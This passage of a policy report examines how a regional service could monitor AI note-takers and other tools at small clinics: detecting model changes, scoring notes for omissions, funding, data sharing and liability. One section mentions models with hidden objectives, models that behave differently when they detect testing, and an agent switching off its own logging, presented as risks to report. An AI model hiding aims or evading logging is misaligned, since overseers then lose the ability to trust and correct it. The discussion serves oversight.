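A model's developer and its host may be different companies. Microsoft, for example, hosts a model developed by the French company Mistral. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask hosts for usage by industry and region, and for how many minutes each month a model was unavailable. A regional service has no obvious way to get these figures. It can partly make up for this by asking all the sellers in its region which model each seller's product runs on. If five products share one model, the service will know whom to call if that model fails.

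The service can learn the most about quality from application usage, which is also the most private information. A simple measure is the share of each draft that the doctor changes before signing. A fall in that share could mean the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them, so the service still needs to look at some notes. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting anonymized conversations from users who consent, but warn that people who know they are sharing may behave differently.

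On impact and incidents, the service is better placed than any developer. Its clinics have the charts, and their staff meet the patients.

Stein and colleagues argue that the three kinds of information are most useful together. Suppose the developer changes a model on Tuesday, doctors start correcting more doses on Wednesday, and a patient receives a wrong dose on Friday. The developer, the seller and the clinic each know about one of these events. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how customers use their models unless somebody tells them. The service can therefore offer developers information about use in exchange for theirs.

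The position paper tests none of its proposals. It suggests that governments request a few figures, see whether they are useful, and adjust. A regional service could do the same with a handful of sellers.

### One fault in many places

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's computer systems made its Claude models give worse answers. Users reported the problem, which at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) notes that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The Decoder reports that the causes were hard to find because the symptoms differed between models and platforms. On September 12, Anthropic added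 an older model to the list of affected models in *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident.

At a clinic whose note-taker ran on such a model, about one note in six, at random, would have been worse. Its doctors might have blamed a noisy room or a busy week. If notes got worse in the same week at thirty clinics with different rooms and doctors, the shared model would be the obvious explanation. This is the best argument for central detection, and it applies across industries, since the same fault could also affect a school's lesson plans and a city's chatbot.

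A second episode shows that the service must also test the finished product. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, got worse for seven weeks in spring 2026 before the company explained why. According to the blogger ice-ice-bear's (2026) summary of that explanation, three changes to the product caused the decline, including a lower default setting for how much the model reasons and a single line of instructions that lowered a test score by 3 percent. The changes did not affect the interface that other companies use to reach the model, so anyone who tested only the model would have found nothing wrong.

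Faults in local setup must be detected locally. A clinic might edit its template so that the note no longer has a section for medications, or move the microphone next to an air conditioner. Tests by the developer, the seller and the service would all come back normal. The evidence would be in that clinic's notes and in complaints from the people who read them.

### Detecting a changed model

The most direct way to catch a version change is to run the same inputs through the product at regular intervals and compare the results. For the note-taker, the service could extend its allergy test to 200 scripted conversations that each cover a whole visit, and check each note against a list of the facts in its script.

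A regional service should not use doctors' own notes as the answer key. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the study of three products, used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections with the visit transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged about 11 and 7 per note. A product that recorded the visit correctly would lose points for disagreeing with such a key.

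The service should also run the set several times on an unchanged version, because the same conversation can produce a different note each time. It can't recognize an unusual result without knowing how much the notes ordinarily vary. It should keep some of the conversations secret so the seller can't tune the product to them.

Researchers have found much cheaper ways to detect that a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which programs use a model. Some endpoints return, along with the answer, the probabilities that the model assigned to several possible first words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests that something has changed.

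| Hourly check of one endpoint | Cost per year | Ability to tell changed models from unchanged ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Comparison of 25 longer answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| One letter, with probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, slightly less than one per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no way to confirm the changes. Only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return the probabilities.

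Their 2026 method works without probabilities. It looks for short prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change to the model can make it favor one of them. The researchers send each candidate prompt three times, with the model's deliberate randomness turned off, and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each of five such prompts and collect three new answers to each every day. If a prompt that used to produce two words now produces only one, the model may have changed. An unchanged model gives three identical answers to an evenly split prompt about a quarter of the time, but does so on all five prompts only about once in a thousand days.

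With this method, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The host's public change log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. Most of the endpoints were inexpensive, so the rate may not apply to the models behind large commercial products.

These methods show that a model has changed, but not how it changed or whether its notes are now worse. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes from ordinary generated text, argues that detecting a change is still useful because people then know where to start looking when an application goes wrong. It would be sensible to send the letter "x" to the model every hour and run the 200 conversations whenever this check signals a change. But the service can send only recordings to a note-taker and can't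 send text directly to the model behind it. The seller would have to run the hourly check or tell the service which endpoint to watch.

### Scoring the notes themselves

Real visits include accents, interruptions and rare diseases that no set of test conversations covers, so the service also needs to review a sample of real notes. Clinicians can compare each note with its transcript, but their findings depend heavily on the instructions they receive.

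The study of three note-takers measured this effect for AI reviewers. It searched 565 notes and found 5,898 possible errors important enough to examine. Two AI models then tried to refute each one, and 618 survived, in 177 notes (31 percent). Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented, 25 percent of notes had a surviving error. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of the surviving errors in a sample of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

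When the researchers gave one of the models a more lenient instruction, it confirmed 79 percent of the same 1,295 possible errors, up from 9 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained an error. A regional service that reports an error rate should therefore publish the instruction that produced it and keep that instruction fixed, so that a change in the reviewer isn't mistaken for a new fault in the system being monitored.

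The two clinicians also judged 13 possible errors that the strict review had rejected, and called all 13 genuine. The strict standard may therefore exclude real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone shows them.

Having another AI model score every note is far cheaper than paying clinicians, but it works poorly on omissions, the most common type of error. Omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in AI notes in the audits that Fox and colleagues cite. To test AI scoring, they removed one fact from some notes they had checked and added or altered one in others. Simple scoring prompts gave a note with an added or altered fact a lower score than the original 79 to 94 percent of the time, counting ties as half. For notes with an omission, the figure was 50 to 63 percent, where 50 percent is what chance would produce.

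In practice the scoring model has no original to compare with, and has to decide whether to flag a single note.

| Scoring method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, average of eight | 8% | 6.5% |
| "Accurate and complete?", yes or no, eight times | 42% | 32% |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each in a separate step | 25% | 3% |
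| The same procedure in a single prompt | 37% | 6% |

A model asked whether anything is missing from a note has no text to examine, so the better methods ask specific questions it can check, such as whether the note records that penicillin caused hives. Even so, the best method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. Almost all of these tests used one model with little room to reason, and a newer or differently configured one may do better. A model from another family, with a simple prompt, flagged about 20 percent of omissions and at most 4 percent of complete notes. The researchers' company has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs its own AI scoring system.

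Human reviewers are not a reliable standard either. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements.

### Thirty clinics with one note-taker

Suppose 30 clinics use the same note-taker, and each writes 200 notes a week. Once a week, the service plays its 200 test conversations and has an AI model score 20 real notes from each clinic, or 600 in all. Normally, 15.4 percent of notes omit something important, the same share as in the study of three products. The scoring model flags 36.9 percent of those notes and 6.2 percent of the others, as the best method above did.

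The service then has to deal with two faults. In the first, an update to the underlying model doubles every clinic's share of notes with an omission. In the second, one clinic edits its template, and 80 percent of its notes now leave out something important.

| Average result in a week | Normal | Faulty update everywhere | Faulty template at one clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conversations with an omission, out of 200 | 31 | 62 | 31 |
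| Real notes flagged at all clinics, out of 600 | 66 | 94 | 70 |
| Real notes flagged at the clinic with the faulty template, out of 20 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The service detects the faulty update the first time it runs the test conversations. It confirms the fault within a week by scoring real notes, because chance alone would rarely take the total above 81. A single clinic with 20 scored notes a week would need more than four months to reach the same conclusion.

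The service can also estimate how common omissions have become, even though the scoring model misses most of them:

True share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With 94 of 600 notes flagged, this gives (0.157 − 0.062) ÷ (0.369 − 0.062), or about 31 percent.

The faulty template doesn't affect the test conversations and barely changes the total. It shows up only at the clinic, where the scoring model flags six notes instead of two. Chance alone would produce six flags at one of the 30 clinics about every other week, so they don't prove there is a fault. The service can quickly settle the question by scoring all 200 of that clinic's notes from the week. About 62 flags, rather than the normal 22 or so, would point to a real fault.

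These results depend on the scoring model's error rates, which the service can't copy from a published study. When Fox and colleagues applied their methods to real notes from commercial products, the settings from their experiment no longer worked and they had to recalibrate. Clinicians could check the rates by reading 40 notes a week, half of them flagged and half not. At 15 minutes each, that is ten hours a week for the whole region, or 20 minutes per clinic.

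The method also requires the product to keep a transcript or recording of each sampled visit.

### What would make a developer answer

Once the service has found the faulty update, it needs the seller to explain and fix the problem, and the seller may need the developer to do the same. The extension centers had trouble getting answers even from records vendors, whose main customers were clinics and hospitals. A large AI developer has far less reason than those vendors to worry about losing thirty clinics. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

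Contracts are the quickest remedy because each clinic already has one with the seller. The contract could require the seller to name the model, mark each note with a version identifier, announce changes two weeks ahead, keep the old version available for testing, and answer the service's questions on the clinic's behalf. The seller can do most of this without the developer's permission. Hosts typically offer fixed versions of their models, so a seller can choose one and announce when it will move to the next. But the seller can't give notice of a change that the host makes without telling it, and an urgent security fix should not have to wait two weeks.

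A clinic that asks for these terms alone will probably get the standard contract. Thirty clinics that buy together have a better chance, especially with a small company that sells mainly to clinics. But doctors showed little interest when the extension centers tried group purchasing, so a purchasing group should get its members to commit before it negotiates. Networks that already buy software for their clinics are best placed to do this. Even all the clinics in a state would have more influence over the seller than over the developer of the underlying model.

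The law could give everyone the same rights without bargaining, but it now gives clinics few. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build products on them. This information goes to the companies selling the products, not to the clinics, and developers of free open-weight models are mostly exempt. Once Article 26 takes effect, it will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but an ordinary note-taker may not count as high-risk.

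California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified one. A service could rerun its tests when such a report appears. But the reports would not cover a change to the instructions a product gives the model, or a fault in a data center. No federal law gives a clinic the right to be told in advance when the model behind its software will change, or to see the developer's logs.

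A national body could ask each developer once and pass the answers to every region. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives regular summary data from payment companies and can legally compel businesses to answer its surveys. They also note that the British and American AI safety institutes had voluntary agreements to test leading developers' models before release, and suggest extending these to cover data from actual use. Voluntary agreements are faster to arrange than laws, but companies with problems to hide may withhold data.

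The most useful data for a regional service would be routine: known faults, the dates of version changes, and the hours when answers were unreliable. None of this requires access to anyone's conversations. The national body would have to be free to pass this data on so that warnings reach clinics. Stein and colleagues warn that conflicts between commercial interests and public safety have arisen where governments have promised companies full confidentiality.

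### Models that run on local computers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download and run them. A clinic might do this to keep patients' conversations in the building. Neither the developer nor any outside host then sees the usage. Stein and colleagues point out that collecting information at scale becomes difficult when many small organizations run models on their own machines.

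Version changes are easy to track. The model stays the same until somebody replaces its file, and a program can calculate a short code from the file. If even one number in the file changes, so does the code. If each clinic's computer sends this code every night, the service knows which model each clinic is running. It still has to check the software and instructions around the model, which staff can change without touching the file.

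This stability depends on who runs the model. An open-weight model hosted by another company can change like any other. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 2025, and 34 of them involved open-weight models.

The main weakness of open-weight models is that they are hard to repair. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said that these models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." The developer can publish a corrected version, but it doesn't know who has the faulty one, and each clinic has to install the correction itself. The service could run one copy for all its clinics, which would let it see how they use the model and replace a faulty version for all of them at once. But an outside body would then have to check the service's work.

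### What a regional service cannot judge

Even 300,000 good notes a year from thirty clinics contain almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's computers, because nobody at a clinic asks it to. To find out, specialists need to try to get dangerous help from the model in a secure setting, preferably with its safeguards switched off. A regional service lacks the staff and access to do this, and publishing its attempts could be dangerous.

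A regional service is also poorly placed to discover whether a model has hidden aims. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A regional service would lack it too. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. A clean result on 200 test conversations is therefore weak evidence about anything except the notes, so the service should not certify a model as safe.

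Developers are best placed to do this work because they have their models' training data, internal workings and usage records. Outside checks matter because developers also have a commercial interest in the result. National institutes can test models with developers' cooperation. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, produced the monitoring report by Rao and colleagues. In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself.

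A regional service can still send these bodies evidence they would not otherwise see. If an agent at one clinic switches off its own logging, or a note-taker gives different answers when a test recording is playing, an analyst should save the records and report the event instead of trying to explain it.

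## Who pays, who holds the data and who can order a halt

A monitoring service needs money for as long as its clients use AI. It also needs legal access to records and some way to get a failing tool switched off. Its founders could arrange each of these in several ways, all with drawbacks.

### What each site would cost

Few figures have been published on the cost of monitoring AI at small sites, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the central team costs $1.5 million a year however many clients it has, and each site costs another $10,000 a year to connect and support.

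Cost per site = $1,500,000 ÷ number of sites + $10,000

| Sites | Share of the central team | Local cost | Total per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150,000 | $10,000 | $160,000 |
| 100 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 | $11,500 |

With 10 sites, the service would cost each hospital about as much as hiring its own analyst. With 1,000, the shared experts account for only 13 percent of the price, so doubling the membership would save each site $750, while halving the cost of local integration would save $5,000. The most likely way to halve that cost is to get records vendors to export scores and outcomes in a standard format, so that the service builds one connection per vendor instead of one per hospital.

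The central team's cost isn't fixed, because more hospitals produce more false alarms to check. At one false alarm per hospital per year, 1,000 hospitals would produce about four every working day. If each takes an analyst a day to check, the service needs four more analysts. At $180,000 a year each, including benefits, they would add about $700 a year per hospital.

The $1.5 million is close to what the government has paid for comparable centers. Gulamali and colleagues report that two telehealth centers of excellence, in South Carolina and Mississippi, received $16.25 million over five years. If that sum covered both, each had about $1.6 million a year. The Los Angeles health center network has $1.45 million a year for all its technology work at 46 centers. In the illustration, monitoring AI at 46 sites would cost $1.96 million, more than the network's whole grant.

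### Where the money could come from

A temporary grant suited the extension centers because their job had an end. Payment by milestone left some of them short of cash, and it would suit monitoring even less. The obvious milestone is connecting a hospital, so the service would be paid for signing up clients but not for reading their alarms. A better contract would pay a yearly amount for each connected site and hold part of it back until the service had passed an outside test of whether it catches planted faults.

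Standing public funding would let the poorest deployers take part. It also makes economic sense, because finding a fault at one hospital protects others that paid nothing for the work. Gulamali and colleagues think long-term public money may be necessary for small organizations to keep using AI well. But legislators can cut a standing budget too, as happened with MS-ISAC, and taxpayers would pay to check products that companies sell at a profit.

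Member fees would make the service less dependent on politics, and members could leave if they didn't find it useful. But the hospitals that need it most can least afford it. MEDITECH's *Thoughts on the HHS RFI on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a blog post from a records vendor with many rural customers, puts the average margin of rural health care organizations below 1 percent and says that roughly half lose money. A hospital with $20 million in revenue and a 1 percent margin keeps $200,000 a year, so a $25,000 fee would take an eighth of that.

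A levy on developers would raise money from the companies that profit from the tools. Drug companies have paid fees toward the federal review of their products since 1992. A 1 percent levy would require $1.15 billion in sales to raise the $11.5 million that 1,000 sites need. Small hospitals probably don't buy that much AI, so the levy would have to cover sales to large hospitals too. Developers would pass some of the cost on to customers. If they negotiated the rate with the service every few years, they would also gain influence over their own monitor.

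Insurers save money when a hospital catches sepsis early, so they have a reason to contribute to monitoring. Gulamali and colleagues note that Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan already rewards providers for using AI tools it considers valuable. But each insurer covers only some of a hospital's patients, so it would rather let the others pay. An insurer might also care more about expensive treatment than about missed diagnoses. Health insurers also have no reason to pay for monitoring a school's chatbot.

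The best funding combination is probably a standing public grant for the central team and a levy on records vendors for the cost of connecting sites, since vendors have the most control over that cost. If each vendor paid what it cost to connect its own customers, vendors whose software exported the data easily would pay less.

### Whether the rural health program pays for it

The $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program probably allows states to pay for AI monitoring, but it doesn't appear to require any. States had to propose spending in at least three of the program's categories. Cicero Institute's *Rural Health Transformation Program RFI Response Analysis* reproduces the federal list. One category is training and technical help for "the development and adoption" of technology, including AI. Another covers technical help, software and hardware for major advances in information technology.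 The only monitoring the federal list mentions is remote monitoring of patients, but a state could reasonably fit an AI monitoring service under either of these two categories.

The institute, a policy group, had asked companies how states should use the money and received 24 proposals. Its summaries of them describe AI that writes notes, predicts illness and runs telehealth, but none mentions checking whether the AI keeps working. MEDITECH argues that small organizations need a more dedicated source of funding, partly because AI needs continuing evaluation for drift and bias. As a vendor, MEDITECH would benefit if the government paid for its customers' technology, but its point about continuing costs is sound.

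Monitoring would take a tiny part of the program's budget. In the illustration, a service for all of the country's roughly 1,350 critical access hospitals would cost about $15 million a year, or 0.15 percent of the program's $10 billion a year. The funding stops after the 2030 fiscal year, so states could sensibly use it to build the connections, which cost most at the beginning, but they would need another way to pay the analysts' salaries.

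### What would make a hospital join

A monitoring service has no equivalent of the federal payments that encouraged physicians to join the extension centers. Community health centers want help. NACHC (2025), their national association, told the government that many lack the expertise to adopt AI effectively and have no clear criteria for vetting products. But centers that want free advice about buying a tool may not agree to send out data about it every month.

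A state that uses its existing rural health grant to pay for a hospital's AI note-taker could require the hospital to connect the tool to a monitoring service as a condition of the funding. Networks that supply software to clinics could include monitoring by default and let clinics opt out. Either approach would reach providers that would never apply for monitoring on their own.

Accreditation could be a stronger incentive. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements, which include ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, a hospital can set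 up its own monitoring or contract with an outside company, such as its records vendor. A public service could presumably provide the monitoring too.

The guidance is voluntary, and Joint Commission and CHAI call it an initial, high-level document. But National Law Review expects it to shape future accreditation, which is one way for a hospital to qualify for Medicare payments. If accreditors required monitoring, joining a shared service would be the cheapest way for many small hospitals to comply. Hospitals that qualify through a state inspection instead would not have this incentive.

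In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI. It is open to critical access hospitals, and Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that applicants must show they have monitoring processes. The commission's leaders say they designed it for small rural clinics as well as major systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey system that had been refining its AI governance for years, was the first organization to earn it (Hughes, August 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). One early example proves little, but certification will probably favor hospitals that already have good monitoring unless somebody supplies it to the rest.

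### The end of the federal AI label

Since January 2025, vendors of certified records software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it. These "source attributes," often called a model card, include who paid for the tool, which patients it suits, how well it performs and how its developer will maintain it. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks.

The federal government is now abolishing both duties. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which ran the extension centers, proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed the model card and 34 of the 60 certification criteria (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, but it still drops the model card. It also ends the federal checks on how vendors monitor drift and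 reduce risk (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments on the model card opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule. Some commenters pointed out that the card's main readers are the hospital staff who buy AI and check its safety.

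The office is probably right about busy clinicians, and MEDITECH also warned that too much information can overwhelm them. But a monitoring service would have been an ideal reader, because its analysts could have compared promised performance with actual results at every hospital. Without the rule, the service will have to ask each vendor for the 31 facts, and its members will need to include them in their contracts.

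Nonalgorithmic concludes that no federal requirement will make developers keep checking a predictive tool after launch. That is too broad, because makers of tools the FDA regulates as medical devices must still report deaths and serious injuries. However, many of the tools inside records software fall outside the FDA's review. The rule therefore increases the need for outside monitoring and makes that monitoring harder.

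ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the HTI-5 final rule, also says the office will focus on connections that use the FHIR data standard and on making more data available through them. If those data come to include AI scores, the $10,000 local cost could fall. The government expects the rule to save $108.1 million a year, mostly for vendors. A levy that recovered a seventh of those savings would pay for the service to every critical access hospital.

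### Sharing patients' and pupils' records

American hospitals don't need each patient's consent to send records to a monitoring service. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main federal law on health information, lets them share records for "health care operations," which include assessing the quality of care. The service would sign a contract as the hospital's business associate and become legally responsible for protecting the records. The rule also lets a business associate combine records from several clients to analyze the operations of each, so the service could compare 40 hospitals.

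Hospitals should send only the data that monitoring requires. HIPAA places no limits on records stripped of 18 kinds of identifier, but that method removes every date except the year, so the service could no longer tell whether a score came before or after the diagnosis. A "limited data set" is more useful because it keeps dates while dropping names, street addresses and record numbers. The recipient must agree not to identify anyone. This would be enough for the sepsis tool. Recordings for the note-taker are harder to strip of identifiers because patients mention names and places as they talk. Some states have stricter privacy laws, and federal law gives records of addiction treatment extra protection.

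For schools, the equivalent law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). It lets a school share pupils' records with an outside organization without parents' consent if the organization does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over how the organization uses them. A monitoring service would therefore need a separate agreement with each school or district, and a way to delete one school's data without losing the rest. The service could monitor some uses of AI without pupil records. For example, an analyst can check a chatbot's lesson plans for errors without knowing who is in the class.

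No single law of this kind covers city offices. Tax, welfare and police records each have their own rules, and a state's public records law may require the service to release documents a city thought were private.

A central store of data can be dangerous even when it is lawful, because one break-in can expose records from many organizations. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes claims for much of the American health system, and exposed the data of about 190 million people. Later that year, a break-in at PowerSchool, which sells records software to schools, exposed the data of tens of millions of pupils. Neither company monitored AI, but both held records for thousands of other organizations.

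A developer may also want the stored recordings to train its next model, or the police may want them to find out who visited a clinic. Patients who fear such uses may avoid the clinic or say less to their doctor. The contract should forbid any use except monitoring and set a date for deleting the recordings, although it can't override a court order.

Keeping the records at each hospital and sending only counts greatly reduces these risks, but in a small town even a count of one can identify a patient, so the public report should combine counts from several months or hospitals.

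### Advice or orders

The service could advise a hospital to stop using a failing tool but leave the decision to the hospital. Hospitals would join more willingly on those terms, and their staff know what would replace the tool. But a hospital may ignore the advice because the tool saves money or because the person who took the call has left, and the patients, who bear the risk, have no say in the decision.

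A power to order suspension would solve that problem but create others, because many alarms are false. Suppose that in a month a working sepsis tool helps one patient whom staff would have missed, while a broken one harms three by falsely reassuring them. If p is the probability that the tool is broken, stopping it is better when

3 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 25%

Suppose the tool breaks about once every ten years at any one hospital, and its alarm goes off falsely about once every four years. About 29 percent of alarms would then be genuine. That is just enough to justify stopping the tool, so a day spent checking the data feed and a few charts could easily change the decision. If four hospitals raise the alarm after the same update, the tool is much more likely to be broken. The threshold for stopping the note-taker is lower because doctors can go back to typing.

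As a reasonable compromise, the hospital could agree in its contract to suspend a tool within two days of a written warning unless a named clinician gives a reason for keeping it in use. The hospital would still decide, but it could not ignore the warning. If the reason is poor and patients are at risk, the service should tell the state agency that licenses the hospital. The FDA can order recalls of medical devices but has little power over tools its rules don't cover.

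### Who is liable for a missed fault

Gulamali and colleagues report that, under present law, the hospital and its doctors often carry the liability once an AI tool is in use, although they may be poorly equipped to guard against misuse. CHCF, a California health foundation, held three focus groups in 2024 with 45 leaders of clinics, hospitals, health plans and community groups that serve people with low incomes. Their chief concern was who would pay for AI's errors.

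The foundation's staff worried that providers might avoid AI if they carried all the risk, and that developers might stop making products for poor clinics if they carried too much of it. Kara Carter, a senior vice president at the foundation, suggested a safe harbor, which would legally protect providers and developers who follow agreed rules.

Protection from lawsuits would give hospitals a strong reason to join a monitoring service. Full immunity would go too far, because an injured patient could be left with nobody to sue. A law could instead let a hospital cite its membership as evidence that it took reasonable care, but only if it had responded promptly to the service's warnings.

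The service's own liability should depend on what it promised. Suppose the tool's sensitivity at one hospital falls from 80 to 40 percent in January. With two sepsis cases a month, even a well-run service may not notice until April. The service would not be at fault if a patient came to harm in February, but it would be if the alarm went off in April and nobody called the hospital until June. The contract should state the expected detection times and how quickly the service must call, and the service should carry insurance for failing to call in time. If the service is a state agency, immunity laws may limit claims against it, so hospitals should check whether they do before relying on it.

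### Helping, inspecting and staying alert

An organization that both helps and inspects hospitals may hear less from them and go easier on them. The extension centers that also reviewed doctors' care for Medicare found that double role awkward. But separate bodies cost more, and a small hospital may have to explain the same problem twice.

The Joint Commission handles a similar conflict by leaving consulting to an affiliate and keeping a barrier between itself and the affiliate. A monitoring service could do the same, letting the inspector see only whether a hospital takes part and whether it responded to the service's warnings. The service shouldn't grade tools it helped hospitals choose unless someone else checks the grade.

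Hospital staff may also become less careful once they know experts are watching. The hypothetical example in the table below shows when this would matter, assuming the service and the staff find faults independently.

| Arrangement | Service catches | Staff catch | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Good service, alert staff | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Good service, relaxed staff | 50% | 10% | 55% |
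| Weak service, relaxed staff | 20% | 10% | 28% |

A good monitoring service is worth having even if staff become less watchful, but a weak one can leave patients worse off. The service should therefore begin each report by listing what it didn't check. It could also send each hospital a practice warning twice a year and record how long a clinician takes to respond.

### National, regional or by profession

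A national service would detect rare faults sooner and have more influence over developers, while a regional one would know its clinics and could visit them. The table's estimates suggest that the analysis would cost less if done nationally, assuming that 1,000 sites are divided among 50 regions and that a small regional office costs $300,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Total per year | Per site |
|---|---|---|
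| One national service | $11.5 million | $11,500 |
| 50 complete regional services | $85 million | $85,000 |
| National analysis with 50 small regional offices | $26.5 million | $26,500 |

Adding regional offices more than doubles the cost of a purely national service. The offices are probably worth the money for small hospitals, since the extension centers did most of their work in person and a warning is useless if nobody on site can act on it. Large hospitals could do without the offices.

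A profession could also run its own service, because specialists know what counts as an error in their field. The American College of Radiology is launching an accreditation program that covers how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). Accreditation can show that a facility monitors its AI, but somebody still has to do the monitoring. If every profession set up its own service, the 20-bed hospital might have to join separate services for scans, sepsis and notes. It would be simpler for professions to define errors and for one service to apply the definitions.

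### Whether developers should do it themselves

Developers and records vendors could do much of this work more cheaply. A vendor that hosts a hospital's records may already hold the tool's scores and the patients' diagnoses, so it would not need a new connection or create a second store of patient data. It knows when it changed the tool, can undo the change, and can use one team to serve every customer. Gulamali and colleagues think that companies selling AI should take on some of the monitoring through their service contracts. A public service would struggle to match the salaries these companies pay, and might give them an excuse to do less monitoring themselves.

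The objection to having a company monitor its own product is that it has little reason to look hard for faults. If it finds one, it may have to tell customers, pay for repairs and face lawsuits. It can also choose flattering measures without lying. For example, Epic's second sepsis model had a sensitivity of 60 or 25 percent at one site, depending on how the researchers counted. Concern for its reputation will make a company careful only if somebody else could discover the fault.

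An outside check found problems in WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI in six states. Six companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, and they earn part of their fee from the money saved when requests are denied. Government records summarized by Nonalgorithmic show that in the first three months, Medicare's managers sent compliance demands to four of the six companies for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned of this only because a civil liberties group sued for the records.

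In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84 percent. That review was part of the process and may have been working as intended, so the gap doesn't prove the AI was wrong that often. The compliance demands are better evidence, and they came from an agency that held the companies' contracts and could demand answers, which a 20-bed hospital can't do.

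A public service could check a sample of vendors' monitoring results instead of repeating all the work. The law could require vendors to monitor their tools and publish the results, and the service could recalculate them from the original records at a random 50 of 1,000 hospitals each year. At $10,000 a hospital plus the central team, that would cost $2 million a year, or $2,000 for each hospital covered. If a vendor had misreported the results at 5 percent of its hospitals, the service would have a better than 90 percent chance of checking at least one of those hospitals.

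Auditing companies' own monitoring works only where a capable company is already doing it. A small company that sells a note-taker may have no monitoring team, and nobody monitors the chatbot that a teacher uses on a personal account. At the 20-bed hospital, the records vendor could monitor the sepsis tool and submit to audits, while the public service monitored the note-taker directly.
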